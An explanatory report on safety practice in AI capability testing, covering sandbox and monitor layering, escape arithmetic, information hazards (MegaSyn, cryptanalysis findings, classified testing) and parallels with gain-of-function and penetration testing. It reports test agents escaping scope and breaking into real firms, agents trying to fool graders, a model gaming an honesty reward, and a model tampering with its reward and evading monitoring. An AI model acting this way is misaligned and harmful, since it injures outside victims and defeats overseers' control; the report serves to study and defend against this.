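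The American practices also include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but all ten are voluntary. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This worry is reasonable because a victim who hasn't noticed a break-in depends on the tester's willingness to report it.

### What the three organisations adopted

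| | AISI, October | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Only with a specific justification, under tighter controls | Off by default; exceptions case by case | None for high-risk runs, apart from a cached service |
| **Task checks** | Correctly specified and solvable as intended | Solvable in principle | None specified for tests |
| **Scope** | Missing limits recognised as a cause | Targets, actions and network limits in every prompt | Rules for prompts among the conditions for restarting work |
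| **Isolation** | Finer network controls inside simulated networks | Hardened sandbox, verified before each evaluation | Virtual machines and two separate layers of network controls |
| **Live monitoring** | Flags or blocks actions outside the scope | Blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person | Alerts staff, who pause the activity unless they can rule out a problem |

Anthropic's rules are the most specific about how to prepare a single test, and they apply to outside organisations that run hacking tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's plan, more than the others, is designed on the assumption that some part of the system will fail. It covers the company's wider research systems, including those used for training, where its agents first began to exchange messages. Several of the plan's tools were still in development in August. AISI describes its changes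 as the first phase of a longer programme, so AISI will probably eventually require more than the table shows.

### Why independence matters more than the number of layers

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. The obvious remedy is to add more layers, which help less if they can fail together.

Suppose that agents try to leave the scope in 1% of the developer's 10,000 runs, or 100 times. Three layers of protection each miss one attempt in 20. If they fail independently, an attempt has a (1/20)³ chance of passing all three, or one in 8,000. The 100 attempts would then produce an average of 0.0125 escapes, or one for every 80 sets of 10,000 runs.

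If a shared fault disables two of the three layers, the remaining one still misses one attempt in 20. On average, five of the 100 attempts then get through, 400 times as many as before, and the chance of at least one escape is more than 99%.

Nobody knows in advance whether such a fault exists. The table below shows what happens if there is a small chance of one that leaves only a single layer working:

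| Protection | Average escapes per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| One layer | 5 |
| Two independent layers | 0.25 |
| Three independent layers | 0.0125 |
| Three layers, 1% chance of a shared fault | 0.062 |
| Four layers, 1% chance of the same fault | 0.051 |
| Three layers, 0.5% chance of a shared fault | 0.037 |

Even a 1% chance of a shared fault makes the expected number of escapes about five times as high, and the fault then accounts for most of them. Adding a fourth layer with the same fault reduces expected escapes by about a fifth, while halving the chance of the fault without adding a layer reduces them by two-fifths.

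In Anthropic's July incidents, two apparent layers of protection, the sandbox and the instructions, shared a fault. Both depended on the mistaken belief that the tests had no internet connection. Because there was a connection, the sandbox was open and the instructions were misleading. Two monitors could have a similar problem if they both rely on an agent's written reasoning, as could two network controls that the same administrator account can change.

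OpenAI draws a similar lesson and wants separate controls for preventing, detecting and stopping an attack. It is also adding technical barriers that stop a compromised service from changing the limits on its own network access. A developer can look for shared faults by asking what single mistake would disable both controls in each pair.

The calculation is too optimistic in some ways. It treats every attempt as equally difficult, but an attempt that passes one layer is probably more likely than average to pass the next. It also treats the attempts as separate, although one agent that finds a way out may tell hundreds of others. The figures of 1% and one in 20 are only illustrations. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one run in five. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 2,000 attempts, and a single working layer would let through about 100 of them.

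The number of attempts therefore matters too. Solvable tasks, clear instructions, better-behaved models and fewer tests all reduce it. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that stops testing where estimates are already precise or stable and continues where they are uncertain. Testers looking for rare successes still need many runs, but not on tasks whose results are already clear.

### Evidence that the measures work

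The best evidence comes from applying new monitors to old incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate system that reviews agents' actions in one of OpenAI's products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

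These results are encouraging, but they come from an incident OpenAI had already studied closely. A monitor may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than the new monitor. The rule is also harder to test using old records.

Anthropic and AISI have given less evidence on how well their changes work. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no escape from its own sandbox, but this result can't show how well the new classifier or the new rules for partners work. AISI has resumed testing, which shows that it considers the risk acceptable again, but it also thought so before July.

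A period without incidents would at first be weak evidence of improvement. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs. Testers would need roughly 70,000 runs without a break-in to be 95% confident that the true rate was now below that, and about 700,000 to show a tenfold improvement. These figures come from the same rule that applies to repeated failures by a model. They assume that the runs are independent and comparable with the earlier ones, and that reviewers catch every incident.

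Testers could learn more quickly by publishing how often agents try to leave their scope, which layer stops them, how many alerts are false and how long it takes to end a run. None of the three organisations has yet published all of these figures for its new measures. Testers could also switch off one layer at a time inside a larger sealed environment, where an agent could harm only simulated outsiders, to see whether the other layers still stop it. An unannounced drill would also test the staff, including whether the person who receives an alert at night stops the run.

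## Keeping dangerous findings, methods and models from spreading

A test can do harm even if no agent leaves its sandbox. Hacking tests produce working exploits, paper-based uplift trials produce attack plans, and testers who fine-tune a model may make it more dangerous. If any of this leaks, it can help attackers who had no part in the test. A risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could misuse it is usually called an information hazard.

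### The four hazards named in 2023

When Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for extreme risks in 2023, they listed four ways in which running the tests or reporting the results could backfire:

1. Advancing and proliferating dangerous capabilities: testers may develop or spread the abilities they are studying.
2. Competitive pressures: a developer that sees a rival's results may rush its own release and spend less time on safety.
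3. Superficial improvements to model safety: developers may train models, deliberately or by accident, to pass the tests without making them safer.
4. Harms during the course of evaluation: a model may hurt people while testers are running it.

Harm during a test is now the best documented of these. It began with a minor case, in which ARC Evals used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues imagined an extreme case, in which a badly run test of whether a model could copy itself ended with the model actually spreading. The incidents of 2026 didn't go that far, but they involved breaking into companies, which is much worse than misleading one worker.

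Something close to superficial safety has appeared in training. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. The rewards came from training tasks, not safety tests, so this isn't quite the problem that Shevlane and colleagues described. But the model was learning to look honest to whatever was scoring it, and a developer that trained on its safety tests could expect the same.

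Competitive pressure is harder to observe, because a company that hurried a release after seeing a rival's results would have little reason to admit it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest a fairly easy precaution, in which developers promptly tell one another about unexpected misbehaviour but, before release, report a dangerous capability only by saying that a model has passed some high threshold.

To limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, they say testers should be careful about sharing results, test questions, elicitation techniques and trained models. Results can be hazardous even without instructions. They repeat a remark about the 1940s, that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was that it was possible. Outsiders would struggle to trace an attack back to a test, so it is hard to know how often such harm occurs. Two well-known cases, one in drug discovery and one in cryptography,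 involved dangerous information that other people wanted or might want, but neither is known to have led to an attack.

### MegaSyn

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a program called MegaSyn, which proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects. Normally, the score rewards a predicted medical effect and penalises predicted toxicity. For the talk, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, reversed the penalty so that the program searched for toxic molecules similar to a known nerve agent.

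Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Several were existing chemical weapons. The scoring models predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than the nerve agent.

The researchers didn't narrow the list down, check whether anyone could make the molecules, or make any themselves. In 2022 they and two co-authors published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that left out the molecules and details of the method. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details that the authors had left in. After five months of review and editing, the journal released the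 article early by mistake, without telling the authors. According to *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, people then emailed the company to ask for the molecules, and the company refused.

Critics disagreed about how much the experiment had shown. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, pointed out that past weapons programmes had often failed in practice at what seemed possible in theory, and thought regulation could be premature.

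von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected more strongly. Everyone in the field already knew that software for avoiding toxicity could be turned around to seek it. A toxic molecule is also a long way from a weapon, which somebody has to manufacture, store and deliver, and states that want chemical weapons already have effective ones. On this view, the publicity would mostly produce alarm, and then rules that slowed medical research without stopping a determined government.

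The worry about causing alarm has some support. Lu and Lewis's *Governance strategies for biological AI* describes the case as the discovery of more than 40,000 molecules more toxic than the best-known chemical agents. But 40,000 was the total number of molecules, not the number more toxic than those agents, and their toxicity was only predicted.

But if specialists already knew the trick, publishing it gave them little help. The article was more useful to people who didn't know it, and Ekins lists later contacts with the White House, several international bodies and the FBI. Those readers needed to learn that the process was easy, and they could learn that without seeing the molecules. The authors were right to leave out the most dangerous part, because the article was almost as useful without it.

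Ekins is less certain about the project as a whole. In later slides, he asks whether the work should have been published and advises researchers to weigh benefits and risks before they start. This is good advice for testers too, because redaction only keeps details out of the published version. When the authors were deciding what to cut, the list was already on a computer that someone could have broken into.

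### Limiting what a test produces and who sees it

Testers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a task whose output isn't worth stealing. Lu and Lewis describe the aim in biology as finding the closest safe proxy, so that testers can judge a model's work as near to the real endpoint as possible without making anything dangerous. For instance, a laboratory task with a harmless organism may require many of the same skills as one with a pathogen. The drawback is that people who doubt the danger can always say the proxy leaves out the difficult part.

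Releasing question sets carries different risks. Someone could fine-tune a model on questions and answers about weapons. The questions could also end up in a developer's training data, and a high score would then be weak evidence of a model's ability. Even a published description of a test can influence the model taking it, as when OpenAI's agents tried to fool a grader they had read about.

Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from spotting badly written ones or running the same test on another model. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues for standard tests because two models' scores are comparable only if testers use the same questions and set-up. But every additional organisation that holds the questions could leak them. A sensible compromise is for a few independent bodies to keep the questions and test every developer's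 models.

Test records also need protection. The transcript of a successful hacking test contains a working attack, and may contain passwords if the agent reached a real system. Deleting these records would keep them from leaking, but Anthropic discovered its break-ins only by searching old transcripts. Testers should therefore keep the records and let very few people or programs open them.

Good security takes a lot of resources, even for a large company. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Among other changes, it cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Small testing organisations can't do this on the same scale, although they may handle equally dangerous transcripts.

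#### Telling defenders first

Some findings are useful only if they reach the people who can act on them. In staged disclosure, the finder tells those people first and everyone else later. Anthropic did this by giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success, because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

Staged disclosure works best when defenders can fix the problem quickly. A software company may be able to repair a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer. SecureBio adds that biological threats reproduce themselves and favour the attacker. A head start of a few months would therefore help defenders much less in biology than it did with Mythos Preview, which strengthens the case for never publishing the details.

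### Reporting how a test was done without its contents

Secrecy makes it hard to distinguish a careful test from a careless one, and a company can use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its drug Vioxx. They propose a reporting standard, STREAM, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers chemical and biological tests that consist of set questions or tasks, and divides a report into six parts:

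| Part of the report | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|
| **Relevance to a threat** | The harm that the test concerns, and any score that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability |
| **Construction and grading** | The number and type of questions, how graders marked the answers and how often they agreed |
| **Elicitation** | The exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on and the methods used to bring out its ability |
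| **The model's performance** | Average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| **Comparison with people** | Who they were, how the testers recruited them and how well they did |
| **Interpretation** | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong and how long staff had to study the results before release |

A developer can publish most of this without helping an attacker. Anthropic, for example, had good reason to keep the marking scheme for its Opus 4 uplift trial private, because the scheme lists steps towards a biological weapon. Explaining the thresholds would have been much less dangerous and at least as important for judging the result. STREAM's main checklist doesn't cover uplift trials, but the same distinction applies to them.

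Some items, such as an example question with the model's answer, are harder to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and include a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer rely entirely on the company that wants to sell the model.

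The standard measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could fill in every part and still describe a poor test, although readers would be more likely to notice. A statement from an outsider is also worth little if that person saw only what the developer selected, or worries about losing access by disagreeing.

### Classified testing

Governments can go further and keep an entire test secret. Their testers can then use intelligence about real attackers and study a serious weakness without revealing that it exists. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and says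 it isn't entirely clear why officials keep it hidden.

Secret testing may prevent serious harm, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. If an agency keeps its tests secret, independent experts can't point out a faulty test that led it to hold back a model, or ask what it missed when it approved a dangerous one. Other developers also lose the chance to check their own models for the problems it found. Officials could make secrecy less harmful by publishing how many models they had tested and delayed, and for what general kind of ability, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

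### Models made dangerous on purpose

Sometimes the most dangerous product of a test is the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning an existing model by standard methods and creating a dangerous ability through what would count as a research advance. They consider the second arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new or stronger properties, and suggest that such work on AI may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

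Anthropic's experiment with a model trained on 80 flawed sets of tasks is a good example of how to study such a model with less danger. The tasks came from real training environments that a model had already exploited in training or that reviewers had found open to cheating.

Anthropic then tested the trained model in invented situations, some based on the incidents at AISI and OpenAI. Whenever the model tried to use a tool, a second language model wrote a plausible response. For example, if the trained model gave a command to break into a server, the second model wrote what the server might have returned. The trained model could therefore "attack" a company for many steps without touching a real system.

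Besides attacking simulated companies, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward, satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Models without training that rewarded cheating behaved less badly in the same hacking simulations, which is strong evidence that such training can make a model willing to do much worse things.

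The method is better for testing whether a model is willing to do something harmful than whether it is able to. The second model might report that an attack had succeeded when a real server would have resisted it. The trained model might also notice that its surroundings were simulated and take more risks. Anthropic partly addressed these problems by running models without the same training through the same simulations, but that comparison can't show exactly what the trained model would do on a real network.

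Simulated tools prevent harmful actions but don't remove all the danger. Advice about biological weapons is hazardous even as text, so testers still have to protect the transcripts. Someone could also steal the model's weights or connect them to real tools by mistake. A thief would probably gain less from this model than from a helpful-only one, because a tendency to cheat graders isn't much use to a criminal.

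Publishing the general method seems justified in this case. Developers can create the same conditions by accident, as Anthropic did when flawed environments got into its ordinary training, so publication helps them more than it helps attackers. The balance would be different for a model that researchers had trained to design pathogens, because it would be more useful to a thief and few developers would produce one by accident.

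### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A model that finds a quicker solution can therefore expose many systems at once. In 2026, Anthropic published one set of such findings and later kept most of another secret.

#### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, was built to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Key strength is measured in bits, so halving it makes a key far more than twice as easy to break. For example, breaking a key might take 2^64 steps instead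 of 2^128.

The work took the model about 60 hours, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* also reports, and cost about $100,000. Anthropic published the result on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No working system used HAWK, so attackers gained almost nothing from the publication, while the public avoided a weak standard.

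Outsiders could also check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that this is very easy for a complete attack like the one on HAWK, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The same disclosure included a second finding that was harder to check, a faster attack on a shortened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. A computer-checked proof can help with such results, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

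A finder could demonstrate some attacks without publishing them. An outsider would create a secret key, and the finder would use the attack to recover it. This would show that the attack worked without revealing how. The attack would have to be practical to run on at least a small version of the system.

#### The secret findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics, were unaffected. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods. They also planned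 to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The secrecy caused some confusion. Three federal bodies had said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, and that the companies named no affected algorithm. Bitcoin owners, for instance, could not tell whether the mathematics behind its signatures was safe.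 In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the blogger Zvi describes unfounded rumours, some of which seem to have come from misreading a computer scientist's prediction about what the companies might be hiding.

Withholding the method is easy to defend, since many organisations will need years to replace their cryptography. The case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker, because the companies and the government have already directed attention to the older methods by saying that the new standards are safe, and rivals have learned from the announcement that there is something to find. Naming the algorithms might help defenders decide what to replace first, although it would also save attackers some searching.

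#### Whether to pause

According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the request came from the NSA, which wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the findings and build on them. The joint statement didn't announce a pause.

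Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers learn to trust a system by trying to break it, and if responsible researchers stop trying, less scrupulous ones may find the weaknesses first. The companies cited this argument in their statement.

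Two of the companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports Goldwasser. Other groups with comparable models could presumably do the same. The officials' fear is also reasonable, since a thief who stole the files could skip the research, and each step towards a practical attack makes the files more valuable. A pause at a few American companies would therefore gain, at most, the time that rivals need to catch up on their own.

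That time is worth more for some kinds of research than others. Pausing attacks on proposed standards would be a mistake, because it might let another scheme like HAWK into use. Turning a known weakness in today's cryptography into a practical attack has less defensive value, since organisations already know that they should move to the new standards. It would help them judge how urgently to move, but it would also create what officials most fear losing. A short pause limited to that work seems reasonable if organisations use the time to replace the vulnerable systems. Even then, it can't fully protect messages already sent, because an eavesdropper may have stored them to decrypt later.

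## What hazardous research in other fields teaches

The officials who want to pause cryptography research and the cryptographers who object are repeating an argument that biologists have had since the 1970s. Other fields have also had to decide whether to look for dangers by coming close to them. Their researchers alter pathogens, build what an enemy might build, or break into computer systems with the owners' permission. The fields settled on very different rules, and AI testing resembles each of them in some respects.

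### Asilomar and the biosafety levels

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined DNA inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues pointed out that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg held off. In July 1974, he and ten others asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind.

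About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out how to resume. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and recommended stricter containment for each higher class. Containment meant physical barriers and, for riskier work, bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, because they thought no existing containment was good enough. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

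The feared accidents didn't happen, and NIH relaxed many of the rules over the next few years. Some had been stricter than necessary, but nobody could have known that in 1975, and it is easier to relax a rule than to recall an escaped organism. A more lasting weakness was that the rules covered accidents but not misuse, because the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

Matching containment to hazard is also the principle behind the four biosafety levels (BSLs) that laboratories use today:

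| Level | Typical organism | Main containment |
|---|---|---|
| **BSL-1** | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | An ordinary bench and good hygiene |
| **BSL-2** | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could splash or spray |
| **BSL-3** | The tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows inwards, two sets of doors and often respirators |
| **BSL-4** | Ebola virus | An isolated area, with sealed cabinets or suits that have their own air supply |

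The choice of biosafety level starts with the organism, but growing large quantities of it, or doing something that sends droplets into the air, can require a higher level than a small test would.

Reporting duties can also increase with the biosafety level (BSL). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the old guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk work. Under the proposed changes, institutions would report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including possible exposures, according to NIH's summary (2026). At BSL-2 they would report fewer events, such as suspected infections and releases that could endanger the community.

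### The bird flu experiments

By the end of 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. Almost all had caught it from birds, because the virus rarely spread between people. Two research teams wanted to find out whether it could start spreading easily from person to person.

At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's team gave the H5N1 virus a few mutations and then passed it from one ferret to the next. Ferrets catch and spread flu much as people do. After ten rounds, the virus could travel through the air between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin built a hybrid virus with a mutated surface protein from H5N1 and the other genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. It also spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died. Both teams worked in an enhanced form of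 BSL-3, but some critics thought the work required BSL-4.

In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but not the details that would let someone repeat the work. Flu researchers then agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a workable way to send the details only to those who needed them. In March, after seeing revised papers, the American advisers backed publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

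Redaction was less useful for the H5N1 research than for the MegaSyn paper, which could leave out the toxic molecules and still show that the search was easy. The useful finding in the H5N1 research was the list of mutations. Health agencies needed it to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, but anyone who wanted to make such a strain needed it too. When a result can't be separated from its hazard in this way, the main decision is whether to run the experiment in the first place.

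The government introduced reviews of such work in March 2012. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes further rules that followed in February 2013, a month after the halt ended.

### From a pause to a ban

The US rules for federally funded work have changed repeatedly since then:

| Date | Main rule |
|---|---|
| **March 2012** | Review seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
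| **October 2014** | Pause funding for work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| **December 2017** | End the pause, and review individual projects likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
| **May 2024** | Widen the review to more pathogens and experiments, from May 2025 |
| **May 2025** | Suspend dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy is ready |
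| **July 2026** | Ban funding for dangerous gain-of-function work |

The 2014 pause followed a bad summer for government laboratories. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, a CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, and none of this was gain-of-function research, but the incidents made it much harder to argue that good laboratories don't make mistakes.

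Under the system that replaced the pause, the health department reviewed a project before funding it. The researchers had to show, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the reviews generally covered the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, along with the plans to reduce them. It also found that agencies could refuse to fund a project whose risks they couldn't mitigate, and that the department did not always share key information about the reviews with the public.

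The May 2024 policy would have sent more experiments to special review, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of gain-of-function research, gave the policy an A minus. He again objected to the secrecy, since the public still wouldn't get detailed information about the projects under review.

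That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it, and the replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

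Before the ban, strong containment could help justify a dangerous experiment, but now it can't. An independent body reviews doubtful projects only to check that the ban doesn't cover them. Researchers must submit a risk mitigation plan, but under the policy it can't be a plan for doing the banned work safely.

The ban is less absolute than it looks, because someone has to judge which consequences are significant, and a footnote calls for weighing the possible medical benefits against the harm. Lipsitch had cautiously welcomed the executive order, but he now thinks the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

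The suspensions of 2025 are a reason to worry about more restrictive policies. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 suspended projects will stay suspended for now, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that critics of this research fear most.

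The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The ban does not cover researchers who work entirely with private money. It also does not cover purely computational work, unless that work involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern.

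### Were the experiments worth the risk?

Supporters say the experiments reveal threats early. Before 2011, some virologists doubted that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, and the ferret studies showed that it might need only a few mutations. Health agencies can look for those mutations in samples from birds and decide which vaccines to prepare. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strict oversight but expects the ban to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

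Critics reply that these benefits are small. A mutation that matters in one strain may do nothing in another, and a country that samples few birds will probably miss the mutation anyway. Researchers can also learn a lot from isolated proteins or from viruses that can't reproduce. Critics' main objection is that an accident could start a pandemic of the kind the work is meant to prevent.

Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, quantified this risk in 2014. Based on American records, they estimated about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a BSL-3 laboratory. They also estimated that an infection with a newly transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the work. Such a pandemic could kill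 tens of millions of people, or more than a billion, so the expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier objected that an average over ordinary BSL-3 laboratories did not describe a specially built one with vaccinated staff, and estimated a risk many orders of magnitude lower. Either side could be wrong by a wide margin, because there have been too few accidents of this kind to check their estimates. But even if the true risk were 100 times smaller than the low end of the critics' range, supporters would need to show that a year of such work saved 20 lives on average, and they have not done so with anything like the precision of the risk estimates.

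The critics therefore have the better argument about the few experiments that could produce a virus able to start a pandemic. Their calculation depends on the enormous number of deaths in a pandemic, so it is no reason to stop work on tuberculosis. A good rule would separate these cases, and the 2026 ban doesn't yet do so clearly.

### Building what an enemy might build

In September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects to assess biological threats. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether a small group could build a germ factory unnoticed. Its team bought commercial equipment, set it up in the Nevada desert and produced harmless bacteria that behave much like anthrax. In Clear Vision, the CIA had a Soviet-designed germ bomblet copied, then tested how well the copy would scatter its contents, without using a live agent. In Jefferson, military intelligence planned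 to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically altered, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The main worry was that the work might violate the treaty banning biological weapons, rather than that it might cause an accident. The treaty, in force since 1975, allows countries to hold small amounts of dangerous agents for protective purposes. It also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents in war, with no similar exception. Critics thought Clear Vision had violated the ban on delivery equipment, and officials inside the government had disagreed about it. The administration maintained that all three projects were defensive.

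Other countries had little way to check the projects, because the United States had left them out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange and, in July 2001, had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Critics argued that any government could now build a germ bomb in secret and call it research. Such projects can weaken a ban that depends largely on trust even if they infect no one, though this harm is hard to measure.

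Such work continued after the disclosure. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the worst biological attack in US history, and the United States greatly expanded its biodefence programme, including threat assessment. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, though outside experts found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

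These projects are closer in purpose to AI capability tests than the ferret experiments are. Bacchus resembled an uplift trial because it measured what people could do with resources they could buy. A harmless stand-in was enough to answer that question. Jefferson had a better reason to use the dangerous strain, because testing a vaccine against a harmless one wouldn't show whether it stops the dangerous one. Similarly, AI testers can usually use a stand-in to find out whether an attack is possible, but may need the real attack to find out whether a particular defence stops it.

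Secret government tests of AI models also raise a milder form of the treaty problem. An agency could use the working exploits it collects while assessing a model to break into foreign networks. The National Security Agency, which sets the classified American standard for models' hacking abilities, also breaks into foreign networks. Other governments have no obvious way to tell whether an agency is collecting exploits to assess a model or to use in attacks.

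### Attacking with permission

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computers, and sometimes their buildings, before a criminal does. The two sides first agree in writing on the targets, the methods, the dates, what to do with any private data, and whom to call if something goes wrong. Without the owner's permission, the same acts would be crimes in most countries. The people most likely to suffer from a mistake have therefore agreed to the risk, unlike people who live near a virology laboratory.

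Security testers need permission from the owner of what they test. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security company Coalfire who had entered a county courthouse at night to test its security. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building and its officials didn't know about the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

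Claude Opus 4.7 made a more serious version of this mistake when it attacked a real company with the same name as an invented one. No human had confirmed that the owners of the machines it could reach had agreed to the test. Human teams routinely check who owns each address when they prepare a job, and AI testers could do the same for every address an agent might contact.

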